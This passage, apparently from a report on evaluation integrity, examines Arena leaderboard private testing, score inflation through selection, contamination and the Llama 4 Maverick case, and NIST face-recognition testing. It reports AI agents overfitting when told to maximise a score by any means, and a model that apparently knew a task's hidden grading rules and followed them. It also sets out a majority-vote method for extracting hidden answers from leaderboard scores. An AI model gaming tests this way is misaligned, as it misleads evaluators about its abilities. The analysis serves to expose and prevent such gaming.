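| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, luck can add 14 points, compared with Arena's figure of 11. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 because it uses an approximation that is too high for so few variants. The paper and Arena therefore differ by only about 7 points. Messing's projection of 10 points for 27 variants, with a similar number of votes, is also close.

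Arena is right that luck adds far less than 100 points at this number of votes. However, four models fell within a 17-point gap in the live experiment, so a gain of 11 to 14 points could still move a model up a few places. That experiment seems to have had fewer votes, roughly 600 to 1,100 per model based on its confidence intervals, which helps explain why the identical copies scored so far apart.

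Arena also argued that "selection bias quickly goes to zero" because new users keep voting. Votes cast after the developer has chosen a winner are free of this bias, but how quickly they correct the score depends on whether Arena keeps the earlier votes. If it does, a bias of 14 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 9 points after another 2,000 votes. Getting it down to 2 points would take about 18,000 more. If Arena used only the new votes, the bias would disappear at once, but after 2,000 votes the score would still have noise of almost 8 points.

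Arena does not say in its published rules that it drops the earlier votes. In July 2026, however, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. It does not give a reason in its changelog.

### Real differences between variants

Most of the gain in the researchers' simulation comes from real differences in quality between the variants. If the scores have a standard deviation of 27 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3, the variants' true quality has a standard deviation of about 26, because variances add. Only about 3 of the 50 points gained by testing 20 variants are then due to luck, and the other 47 would remain however many new votes came in.

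The paper's appendix also explains that the gain doesn't vanish with more votes when variants truly differ, but it calls the entire gain "bias". *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that helping developers choose the best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Arena has the better argument about the winning model's score, since most of the simulated gain is real. But customers benefit only if the developer releases the variant it tested and voters' preferences are a good guide to usefulness. Both conditions came into question with the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had customised "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

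Neither side established how large these real differences usually are. Arena said the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. In its reply, Arena did not report how much the private variants on its site had differed, although it had their scores. The only direct evidence is the pair of Aya Vision 32B variants. Allowing for noise, their 38-point gap is consistent with a standard deviation in quality of about 24 points, close to the 26 implied by the simulation. But one pair from one developer is far too little evidence to show how large the differences usually are.

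### Who got to choose

A comparison between companies can be unfair even when the gains are real. A rival that entered only one variant might have had another as good as the winner but no way to identify it, so the ranking would be weak evidence of which company was better at building models. Singh and colleagues simulate a case in which a weaker family of models outranks a stronger one in this way.

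"The Leaderboard Illusion" accuses Arena of an "unstated policy" of letting a few preferred companies test many variants privately. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 1, 2024, and was the same for every developer. It said larger companies submitted more models because they developed more. It added that Cohere had itself tested two to three times as many unreleased models in 2025 as OpenAI or xAI had.

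The March 2024 policy gives each side some support. LMSYS (2024), the university collaboration that started the site, openly described anonymous testing, private results and the developer's right to withdraw a model, but it set out the procedure for one model at a time. In its reply to the paper, Arena promised to "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants, which suggests that this was not explicit in the earlier rules.

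Cohere's experience also suggests that the practice was not widely known. The company had submitted models since March 2024, yet its researchers say they learned about it only after contacting Arena that November. They found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that Arena had told only certain developers. Academic laboratories may instead have had fewer unreleased variants to test. Two smaller companies, Reka and StepFun, had one private model each. The paper gives fairly good evidence that some developers did not know what they were allowed to do, but it does not show that Arena turned anyone away.

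Private testing also gives a developer more of the site's prompts, which it can use to improve its models. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The researchers estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI received 20.4%.

The two sides also argued about how much data went to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8%, which left out models such as Llama and Gemma because their licences are more restrictive, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The revised paper gives 29.7% for models with such licences and 8.9% for fully open-source ones. These add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains on this point.

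### How Arena changed its rules

Arena began to revise its rules soon after the dispute. In a policy dated May 27, LMArena (2025) stated that all developers could test multiple variants before release. It also introduced a "provisional" label for the scores of models whose developers had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. The ten variants that the researchers attributed to Google would not have triggered the label.

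In September 2025, Arena replaced this with a "preliminary" label for any model that it had tested anonymously before release. The label applies even if the developer tested only one or two variants. However, Arena no longer specifies how many new votes a model needs to lose the label, only that it needs "enough".

Arena also lowered the usual number of votes for a rating. In May 2025 it tested public models until they had 3,000 votes, or fewer if the confidence interval was already narrow enough to separate a model from its neighbours. By April 2026 the stated minimum was 1,000, though Arena said it typically collected more. At 1,000 votes, a developer that published the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would gain 22 points on average, compared with 13 at 3,000. The larger gain makes the votes collected after release more important.

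Other rules deal with developers that want a score before their model is generally available. Under the policy current in October 2026, Arena will publish one if the developer does the following:

- makes the model available in Arena's direct chat
- publicly commits to a general release within two weeks of the score's publication
- confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release
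- gives Arena access to the model for at least 30 days

Arena marks such a score as preliminary. If the developer misses the deadline, withdraws access early or releases a different model from the one tested, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena does not explain in its rules how it would detect a difference between the two models.

The rules require written confirmation only for publishing a score early. A developer can instead test a model anonymously, release it through its own service and then have it listed without written confirmation, even though votes from the anonymous test can count towards the preliminary score. The 30-day access requirement applies to both routes.

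### What Arena adopted

The researchers made five recommendations, which they described as urgent. By October 2026, Arena had fully adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers can withdraw unreleased models, and Arena shares the results with them privately | No |
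| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per developer | Developers can test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena can retire models for several reasons, with no quotas | No |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the rankings fastest | Released models typically have an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments | Partly |
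| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles | Yes |

The first recommendation would still have allowed private testing. Singh and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons to test unreleased models anonymously, but they object to letting a developer decide afterwards which scores the public sees. They also ask developers to disclose how many variants they tested before each launch, which Arena's rules do not require. Arena confirms in its FAQ that it lists a code-named model's score only if the company decides to release the model and the model meets Arena's other requirements.

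Arena limits the total amount of private testing. Every battle must include at least one released model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two released models. Unreleased models can therefore fill at most 40% of the places in battles. The rules don't prevent one company from taking most of those places.

The paper's recommendations about retired models came from its finding that 205 of the 243 models on the public leaderboard had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. According to the paper, 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones were retired or inactive.

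Retiring a model can affect rankings because its score still reflects older prompts while users' prompts keep changing. The researchers simulated this with four models and two kinds of task, one of which gradually replaced the other. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order of the four. The public list shows which models Arena has retired, but it does not correct the scores.

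On the fourth recommendation, Arena moved some way towards equal treatment. In 2025 it gave extra battles to new models and the top ten. The April 2026 rules still mentioned selecting new or leading models more often, but the October version mentions only adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. Arena says it reweights the votes so that unequal selection does not bias the scores. Reweighting would not equalize how much data developers receive, and Arena still shares conversations from private tests with them to help improve their models.

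## Tuning a version for the test

Developers can also use the scores and conversations they get from private testing to change the next version. Some changes will improve the product, but others will raise the Arena score with little benefit to people who use the model elsewhere.

### Ordinary improvement and tuning

Larch's variant B gained six points from practice on exercises like the test's questions. If it also gained six points on a new test of the same skill, Larch would have taught it the skill. If it gained nothing on the new test, the whole improvement would be tuning for the original test. A gain of two or three points would mean the improvement was part skill and part tuning.

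Fair tuning is harder to distinguish from unfair tuning when a test's publisher supplies practice material. OpenAI trained o3-preview, an early version of its o3 model, on public tasks from ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Such training does not expose the hidden answers, and it may well make the model better at puzzles in general. But the score no longer shows how the model would do on a kind of puzzle it had never been trained on, which some readers want to know.

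Researchers disagree about what to call such practice. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counts a model as contaminated if its training included material from the same distribution as the test, even if the developer did this intentionally. Its reason is that such training undermines claims about what a model can do after seeing only a few examples. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing", which is practice on similar examples, from "benchleaking", which is training on the test's own questions or answers. Practice seems acceptable if the developer claims only that its model can solve puzzles of this type, but not if the developer presents the score as evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar problems.

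### Learning the answers from the scores

A developer can raise its score on a fixed test without seeing the answers or improving its model. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple way to do it. Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator returns a score for each submission but keeps the answers secret. The cheat takes three steps:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
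2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%, which will be about half of them.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

A random list gets half the questions right on average, and its score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The kept lists were lucky, and their average score is about 0.4/√n above one half. On any single question, then, a kept list is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. That makes one list almost worthless, but the lists err independently, so a majority vote cancels much of the error. With k/2 lists voting, a normal approximation gives:

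expected score ≈ 1/2 + 0.23 × √(k/n)

Blum and Hardt prove that the gain is of order √(k/n). It grows much faster than the gain from publishing the single luckiest list, as these figures for a test of 4,000 questions show:

| Random lists submitted | Gain from the best single list (points) | Gain from the majority vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 11 |

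The final list would still get only 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attack strongly inflated the score on those 4,000, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to chance. Rounding the published scores stops the attack only if the rounding is very coarse. With 4,000 questions, the attack works as long as the scores are accurate to within about 1.6 points. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded to a thousandth of a point.

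A team that tries many small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score can pick up information about the hidden answers, just as it could by submitting random answers, which serious developers do not do. Machine learning researchers call the result overfitting, meaning that a model fits the peculiarities of one dataset and does worse on new data.

### Baidu and the ImageNet server

The best-known case of excessive submission involved the Chinese internet company Baidu. ImageNet ran an annual contest in which software sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and between contests researchers could send results to its test server twice a week. On June 2, 2015, the organisers reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions since November 28, 2014. A single account that kept to the limit could have made about 48 in that time. More than 40 of the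 team's submissions came in five days in March.

According to ImageNet (2015), a team that submitted so often could choose the best of many nearly identical models by their test results, for a "small but potentially significant advantage". It could also use the test data to decide which methods to develop further. The organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to submit for 12 months.

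Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58% in May, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft in February, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). The test had 100,000 images, so a score near that error rate has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. Choosing the luckiest of 200 equally good models would lower the error rate by at most about 0.18 points on average, and by less if the models tended to fail on the same images. That is less than Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. But this calculation leaves out the second advantage, and nobody outside the team could tell how much the scores had guided its research.

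The team apologised, and Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, after an internal inquiry. The company said he had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Wu denied cheating. The upload page told users that "you" could not make more than two submissions a week, and he took this to apply to each person rather than each team. By his count, five authors could therefore have made about 260 submissions in half a year. He admitted that the team had twice made more than ten submissions in a week and called this a mistake. His reading could justify about 200 submissions, but it does not explain why five authors needed 30 accounts.

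### Limits, hidden tests and the Ladder

A submission limit reduces how much a developer can gain by tuning a version to the test. On a test of 4,000 questions, the majority-vote attack would gain about 2.6 points with two submissions a week for half a year, compared with 11 points with 1,000 submissions. NIST allows face recognition developers one submission every four months. A limit also slows down honest developers, and enforcing it depends on the evaluator knowing who is behind each account, as the Baidu case shows.

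Another remedy is to reserve part of the test for the final ranking. Kaggle scores every submission on two sets of questions but shows contestants only the public score until the competition ends. The private scores then decide the winner. Contestants cannot have used the private scores to tune their entries because they had not seen them.

A permanent leaderboard has no final day, so its operators need a different arrangement. *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) describes one for search software. The operators limit how often a group can submit, and they publish every submission, which lets others see who may be tuning to the test. They also include some queries that do not count towards the public score. If a group's public results improve over many submissions but its results on the uncounted queries do not, it has probably overfitted.

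*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, has a published part, a secret part that determines the ranking, and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the secret part if it leaks. A new model that scores much higher on the published part than on the secret one was probably trained on the published questions. This check works only if the secret questions stay secret, but an evaluator that runs a model on the developer's own servers must send the questions there.

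Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, gives developers less information. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the developer's previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise shows the previous best again. Suppose the margin is one point and Larch's first model scores 70. If the second scores 70.6, the leaderboard still shows 70, and Larch learns only that the change was not a clear improvement. If a third scores 71.3, the leaderboard shows 71, because the algorithm also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin.

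This limits overfitting because few submissions can produce a new score. On a scale of 0 to 100 with a one-point margin, a developer can make at most about 100 advances, however many models it submits. There are then relatively few possible sequences of feedback, and so relatively few models that the feedback could lead a developer to build. Blum and Hardt use this count to prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is at most of this order:

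(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so making ten times as many barely changes the bound. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n).

It is hard to choose the margin in advance, so Blum and Hardt offer a version of the Ladder that sets it automatically. A new submission must beat the old one by at least one standard error of the difference between them, calculated question by question. They tested this version on 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition to predict the quality of photographs. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few neighbouring entries in the top ten changing places. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the trial shows that the Ladder barely distorts a ranking that was already sound. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from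 the simulated attack, in which it allowed only a small bias.

The Ladder's guarantee weakens if one developer holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. With 30 accounts, as in the Baidu case, the test would need about 30 times as many questions.

Developers may lose little from getting less feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. Some agents received a full score after each attempt. Others learned only whether the attempt had beaten their previous best, a stricter form of the Ladder. The agents with yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as the others. On a test of 5,000 items, with 50 attempts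 and at most seven improvements, the researchers could guarantee with 95% confidence that the final score was within 4.7 points of the true figure.

### Why older competitions held up

In older competitions, overfitting from repeated scores was much smaller than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores usually matched closely. Even among the top 10% of submissions, the public score was typically less than one percentage point above the private score.

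They found three clear exceptions among the 34 accuracy competitions. In one, the organisers had not divided the questions at random. Another had a public test of only 90 items, and a third had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people. Small tests give noisier public and private scores and are easier to exploit, as the √(k/n) formula implies.

Two image tests gave a similar result after years of heavy use. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on ImageNet and 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one, so later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. They should have lost the most if researchers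 had mainly been tuning to the old images, which suggests that the new images were harder in some way.

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the last one in effect follow the Ladder's rule on their own. Bertran and colleagues add that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe briefly. When they gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), it could largely match the original agent's results without access to the test. A description that short has little room for quirks of particular test items.

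Both explanations depend on developers not trying to exploit the test. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means, overfitting was common. At 38 of the 102 points where the agents had improved their score, that score was more than 10% better than their score on fresh data.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose settings such as the learning rate by their results on either the test or separate data. Choosing on the test inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data were divided. The ranking barely changed if every model was tuned on the test, but it was unfair to compare a model tuned that way with one that wasn't. Such unfair comparisons are likely on a leaderboard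 where some developers get many more private results than others.

### Language models and leaked answers

Kaggle's contestants could learn about the hidden answers only through their scores. Language models, however, train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where the questions and answers of many public tests are available, so a model can learn a test's answers before its developer submits anything. The reassuring results from older competitions do not cover this, and neither submission limits nor the Ladder would prevent it.

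Some recent comparisons have found little sign of a problem. *GIM* (2026) tested 47 model configurations on public and private questions and found a correlation of about 0.97 between the two sets of results. In *NitiBench+*, 13 models' scores on the published and secret parts differed by at most 0.16 points. But both papers introduce new tests, so the models probably had little opportunity to train on the public questions. These figures are more useful as a baseline for detecting later leaks.

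*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looked for inflated scores after a test's publication. It compared 90 models' results on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, with their results on an older set of problems, MATH-500. Models released after the competition did slightly better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The method could also miss some inflation, because all the models came out after MATH-500 and might have been trained on it.

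Other results are less reassuring. *NitiBench+* recounts that several families of models did up to 13% worse on GSM1k, a private copy of a public arithmetic test, than on the original. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, most models did better on the 500 public tasks than on the 500 private ones. The average gap was 8.4 percentage points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. Easier public tasks could explain a gap that all models share, but they less readily explain why the gap differs between developers. The paper treats those differences as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination, because it compares only a few models from each company.

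A large gap can also come from a very small test. In a 2025 competition for AI agents, one entry scored 45.45 on the public leaderboard and 63.64 on the private test, overtaking several entries that had been 18 points ahead of it. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) attributes such reversals to strategies that overfitted the public score. But the reported scores are all multiples of one eleventh. If each test had 11 tasks, the entry gained 18 points by solving just two more tasks, which could well be luck.

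*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides the most direct evidence of leaks. It first repeats an experiment with MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 programming tasks from an existing test. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

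The paper then checks whether models can state grading rules they haven't been given. One task asks for a piece of music in the style of a Bach chorale, and a hidden test requires each of the four voices to stay within a certain range. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges, which the instructions didn't mention. It stated apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. An AI judge identified these cases, and a model might guess some rules, such as a normal range for a soprano. But Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) had earlier found that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a guess.

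Leaks are even clearer in some base models, the versions that developers produce before training a model to follow instructions. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and in one case copied a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

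When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them. The results do not show whether Baidu included the tests deliberately or collected them by accident with other web pages, but the original scores would mislead readers in either case.

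### Training on Arena conversations

Visitors to Arena often ask the same things, even though they can ask whatever they like, so the test is easier to memorize than one would expect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 197,217 short conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

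Arena's visitors also ask about some subjects more than others. A sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A developer with many recent Arena conversations therefore has a good idea of what next month's voters will ask. It can train on those conversations or use them to decide how much mathematics, code or Russian to include in its other training data.

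To estimate how much this helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena: none, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from Arena. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test.

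| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled with little tuning of the training process, and the researchers consider this a conservative estimate of the benefit. If Arena's voters had the same preferences, the gain would equal about 200 points on Arena's rating scale.

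That is a big assumption, because ArenaHard is a fixed list of prompts, and GPT-4o, not human voters, judged the answers. The researchers point out that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from comparing existing models, and the correlation might be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena data. A company that already trains on plenty of ordinary chat would probably also gain less than these small models did.

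The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from tuning, either. Singh and colleagues argue that the gain was highly specific to Arena, since MMLU scores fell slightly. However, MMLU tests factual knowledge, which practice at answering people's questions would not necessarily improve. Training on real conversations could still make a chatbot better at conversation in general. A fairer check would have used chat prompts from outside Arena. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but much weaker evidence that it helps only with those.

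### The two Mavericks

A developer can also build a separate version for the test. Meta did this with Llama 4 Maverick, which it released in April 2025 for anyone to download. In its announcement, Meta praised the model's performance relative to its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

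The words "experimental chat version" were the only sign in that sentence that the score belonged to a different model from the one Meta had released. They were easy to overlook. The software developer Simon Willison missed them when he reported Maverick's second place in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, and he later added a correction. AiNews reported that Meta also described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality". It was listed on Arena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

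Users soon noticed that the two versions wrote differently. The experimental one gave longer, livelier answers full of emoji, while the public one was more concise, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so people could judge for themselves.

In a statement that Willison quoted on April 8, Arena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Arena also promised to update its policies and add the public version to the leaderboard. By April 12, that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder warned that score differences between models were often marginal. Even so, at Arena's normal number of votes,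 choosing the luckiest of 27 variants would usually gain a developer only a few places, so luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places.

Meta denied any misconduct. It said that it had made the experimental version to explore improvements in chat and had never hidden it. The label on Arena and the announcement did both disclose it. Company executives also rejected speculation that Meta had trained its models on test data. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, acknowledged that Llama 4's quality varied between services and said it would take time for all of them to get the public model working properly.

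In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

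LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a different approach to AI. His remark about different models fits what Meta had disclosed about Arena and suggests that the practice extended to other benchmarks, though the report does not say which ones. The remark does not contradict Meta's denial that it trained on test data, since a company can choose a different model for each test without seeing the answers.

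The fall from 2nd to 32nd shows how strongly Arena's voters preferred the experimental version, but not that this version was worse for other purposes or that it was popular only because of emoji and long answers. People may like a chatty answer when they compare two side by side but tire of it in daily use, or they may keep liking it. If Meta had released the experimental version, customers could have found out which was true, and the announced score would at least have been for the model they were using.

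## Face recognition: the algorithm tested and the product in use

Meta's second-place score on Arena belonged to a model it had not released. Developers of face recognition software may likewise sell customers something different from what they sent to NIST, the US standards agency, for testing. This can happen even though NIST's rules are much stricter than Arena's and leave developers little room to hide a poor result or tune their software to the test.

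### How NIST scores an algorithm

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a template, a set of data that describes the face. It then compares two templates to calculate a similarity score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. The software can compare a face with a single photograph, as at a passport gate (one-to-one matching, or verification), or search a database for the face (one-to-many matching, or identification).

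The software makes a false match, or false positive, when it accepts photographs of two different people as the same person. It makes a false non-match, or false negative, when it rejects two photographs of the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches, so neither error rate means much without the other.

In its one-to-one test, NIST compares algorithms' false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate, by default one in a million. In March 2026, for example, an Iris ID algorithm missed 1.08% of genuine matches in one category at that setting. This placed it 112th among more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

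A false match rate of one in a million is strict for a passport gate but not for searching a large database. At that rate, one search of 19 million photographs, roughly the number that British police hold, would produce about 19 false matches on average. A one-to-many system therefore needs a stricter threshold or people to check the candidates. NIST tests one-to-one matching and one-to-many searching separately.

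False matches in a database search can also do more harm. Patrick Grother, who led NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences, said in a NIST statement that someone whose phone fails to recognise them can usually try again. A false match in a police search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. At least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to such errors by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

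For the 2019 study, NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from the working databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and none came from social media. Developers therefore could not have collected the test photographs from the web, whereas language model developers can collect many public tests that way.

### What the rules prevent

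Developers send NIST compiled software, which the agency can run without seeing the source code. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), developers cannot enter anonymously, and NIST publishes all results. A developer can withdraw without being mentioned in the reports only if it does so before NIST receives the software. On Arena, by contrast, a developer can see an unreleased model's score before deciding whether to withdraw it.

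A developer can still compare dozens of versions in its own laboratory and send NIST the best one. This is much less of a problem than publishing the best of several NIST scores, because NIST tests that version again on different photographs.

NIST's public record of submissions has some gaps. Grother and colleagues explain that if software crashes or runs too slowly, NIST stops the test and asks for a corrected version. It does not post results for software that is too slow, though it may disclose that the software failed to finish. NIST's main results pages list only a developer's two most recent algorithms, so an older algorithm can drop off even if it outperforms its successors. NIST also may not test older algorithms on new sets of photographs.

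This rule also limits how quickly a developer can get a poor result off the main list. An algorithm drops off after two newer entries, which would take at least eight months because developers can submit only one every four months. Even then, NIST keeps the old reports in a public archive.

NIST says the four-month limit is meant to slow down tuning to the test data and save computing resources. NIST renamed the recognition test the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) in 2023, and the limit was still in force in April 2025. NIST does not supply training photographs, and it forbids the software from adapting to the photographs it processes.

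The software must not contact other computers either. A network connection could let it copy the test photographs or get help from a larger system elsewhere. If NIST detects an attempt, it will stop all of that organisation's tests and delete its test reports, and it may make the violation public.

Before the full test, NIST checks that the software gives the same results on its computers as on the developer's. NIST and the developer each run the software on the same validation photographs, and the templates and similarity scores should be identical. If they differ, the developer can fix the software or ask NIST to continue anyway. The check shows whether NIST is running the submitted software correctly, but it does not involve the copy that customers receive.

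### Prototypes and products

The prototypes that developers send to NIST must be stable, but they don't have to be in use yet. NIST said in 2019 that it does not test finished commercial products.

Testing prototypes lets universities take part and lets companies learn how good a new algorithm is before they build a product around it. It also gives NIST software that it can run in a uniform way. NIST uses Linux computers and expects developers to separate the core algorithm from parts such as the user interface. However, a customer buys a whole system, including the algorithm's settings, and that system may contain an older algorithm than the one tested, or one from a different product line.

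A congressional hearing in February 2020 showed how easily people can confuse the algorithm tested with the product in use. John Wagner, a senior official at US Customs and Border Protection, which uses face recognition to check travellers, told Congress that NIST had ranked an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC first or second in most categories, according to GovCIO Media's *CBP's Facial ID Tech in Focus at House Hearing*. Wagner acknowledged at the hearing that the agency was still using an earlier version and planned to install the one NIST had tested, NEC-3, the following month, according to Nextgov's *CBP Is Upgrading to a New Facial Recognition Algorithm in March* (2020).

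NIST could not have found the mismatch from its own test. HSToday reported that Charles Romine, NIST's representative at the hearing, said NIST had no independent way to tell whether the algorithms it tested were identical to those in the field. The border agency and NIST had agreed on a full test of the system in operation, including a version of the algorithm that NIST's regular programme had not yet evaluated.

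In its agreement with developers, NIST promises to use each submission only for the agreed test and not to pass it to anyone else without the developer's written permission. Without that permission, a customer cannot get a copy of the tested software from NIST to compare with its own. When developers quote their results, they must add that NIST does not endorse any product or company. The agreement does not require them to state which of their products, if any, contains the tested algorithm.

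### Vendors that stayed out

Developers can also decline to take part. NIST's 2019 study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry, but none from Amazon, which sold its Rekognition service to police.

Amazon had given its reasons earlier that year in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. In it, the executive Matt Wood wrote that the service used several models together with Amazon's own processing, storage and search systems. He said that it could not be downloaded, and that testing parts of it separately would not reproduce what customers used. He added that Amazon would welcome working with NIST on a suitable test.

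Wood's distinction between a component and a product was reasonable. A Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2019) also noted that NIST had tested algorithms "detached from the cloud", unlike the products that companies sell. But this difference does not explain why Amazon could not submit its core algorithm. Grother told The Washington Post that Microsoft and other companies with cloud-based systems had done so, and that the test remained open to Amazon.

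Outside researchers could test Rekognition by using the service like any other customer. When one group reported poor results, Wood objected to the study's design, saying the researchers had tested a feature that guesses attributes such as gender, which is separate from face recognition. He also objected that they had tested an outdated version, from before a set of improvements in November 2018. A cloud provider could raise that objection against almost any outside test, because it can update its service before the researchers publish.

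Clearview AI, which sells police a tool for searching billions of photographs from the internet, did not enter NIST's test until 2021. It relied instead on an October 2019 test by a three-person panel. The panel rated the software "100% accurate" in its report, which Clearview's lawyer Ekeland (2020) sent to Senator Edward Markey. The panel had searched for 834 federal and state legislators in Clearview's database of 2.8 billion images, checked the top two matches for each, and found no errors.

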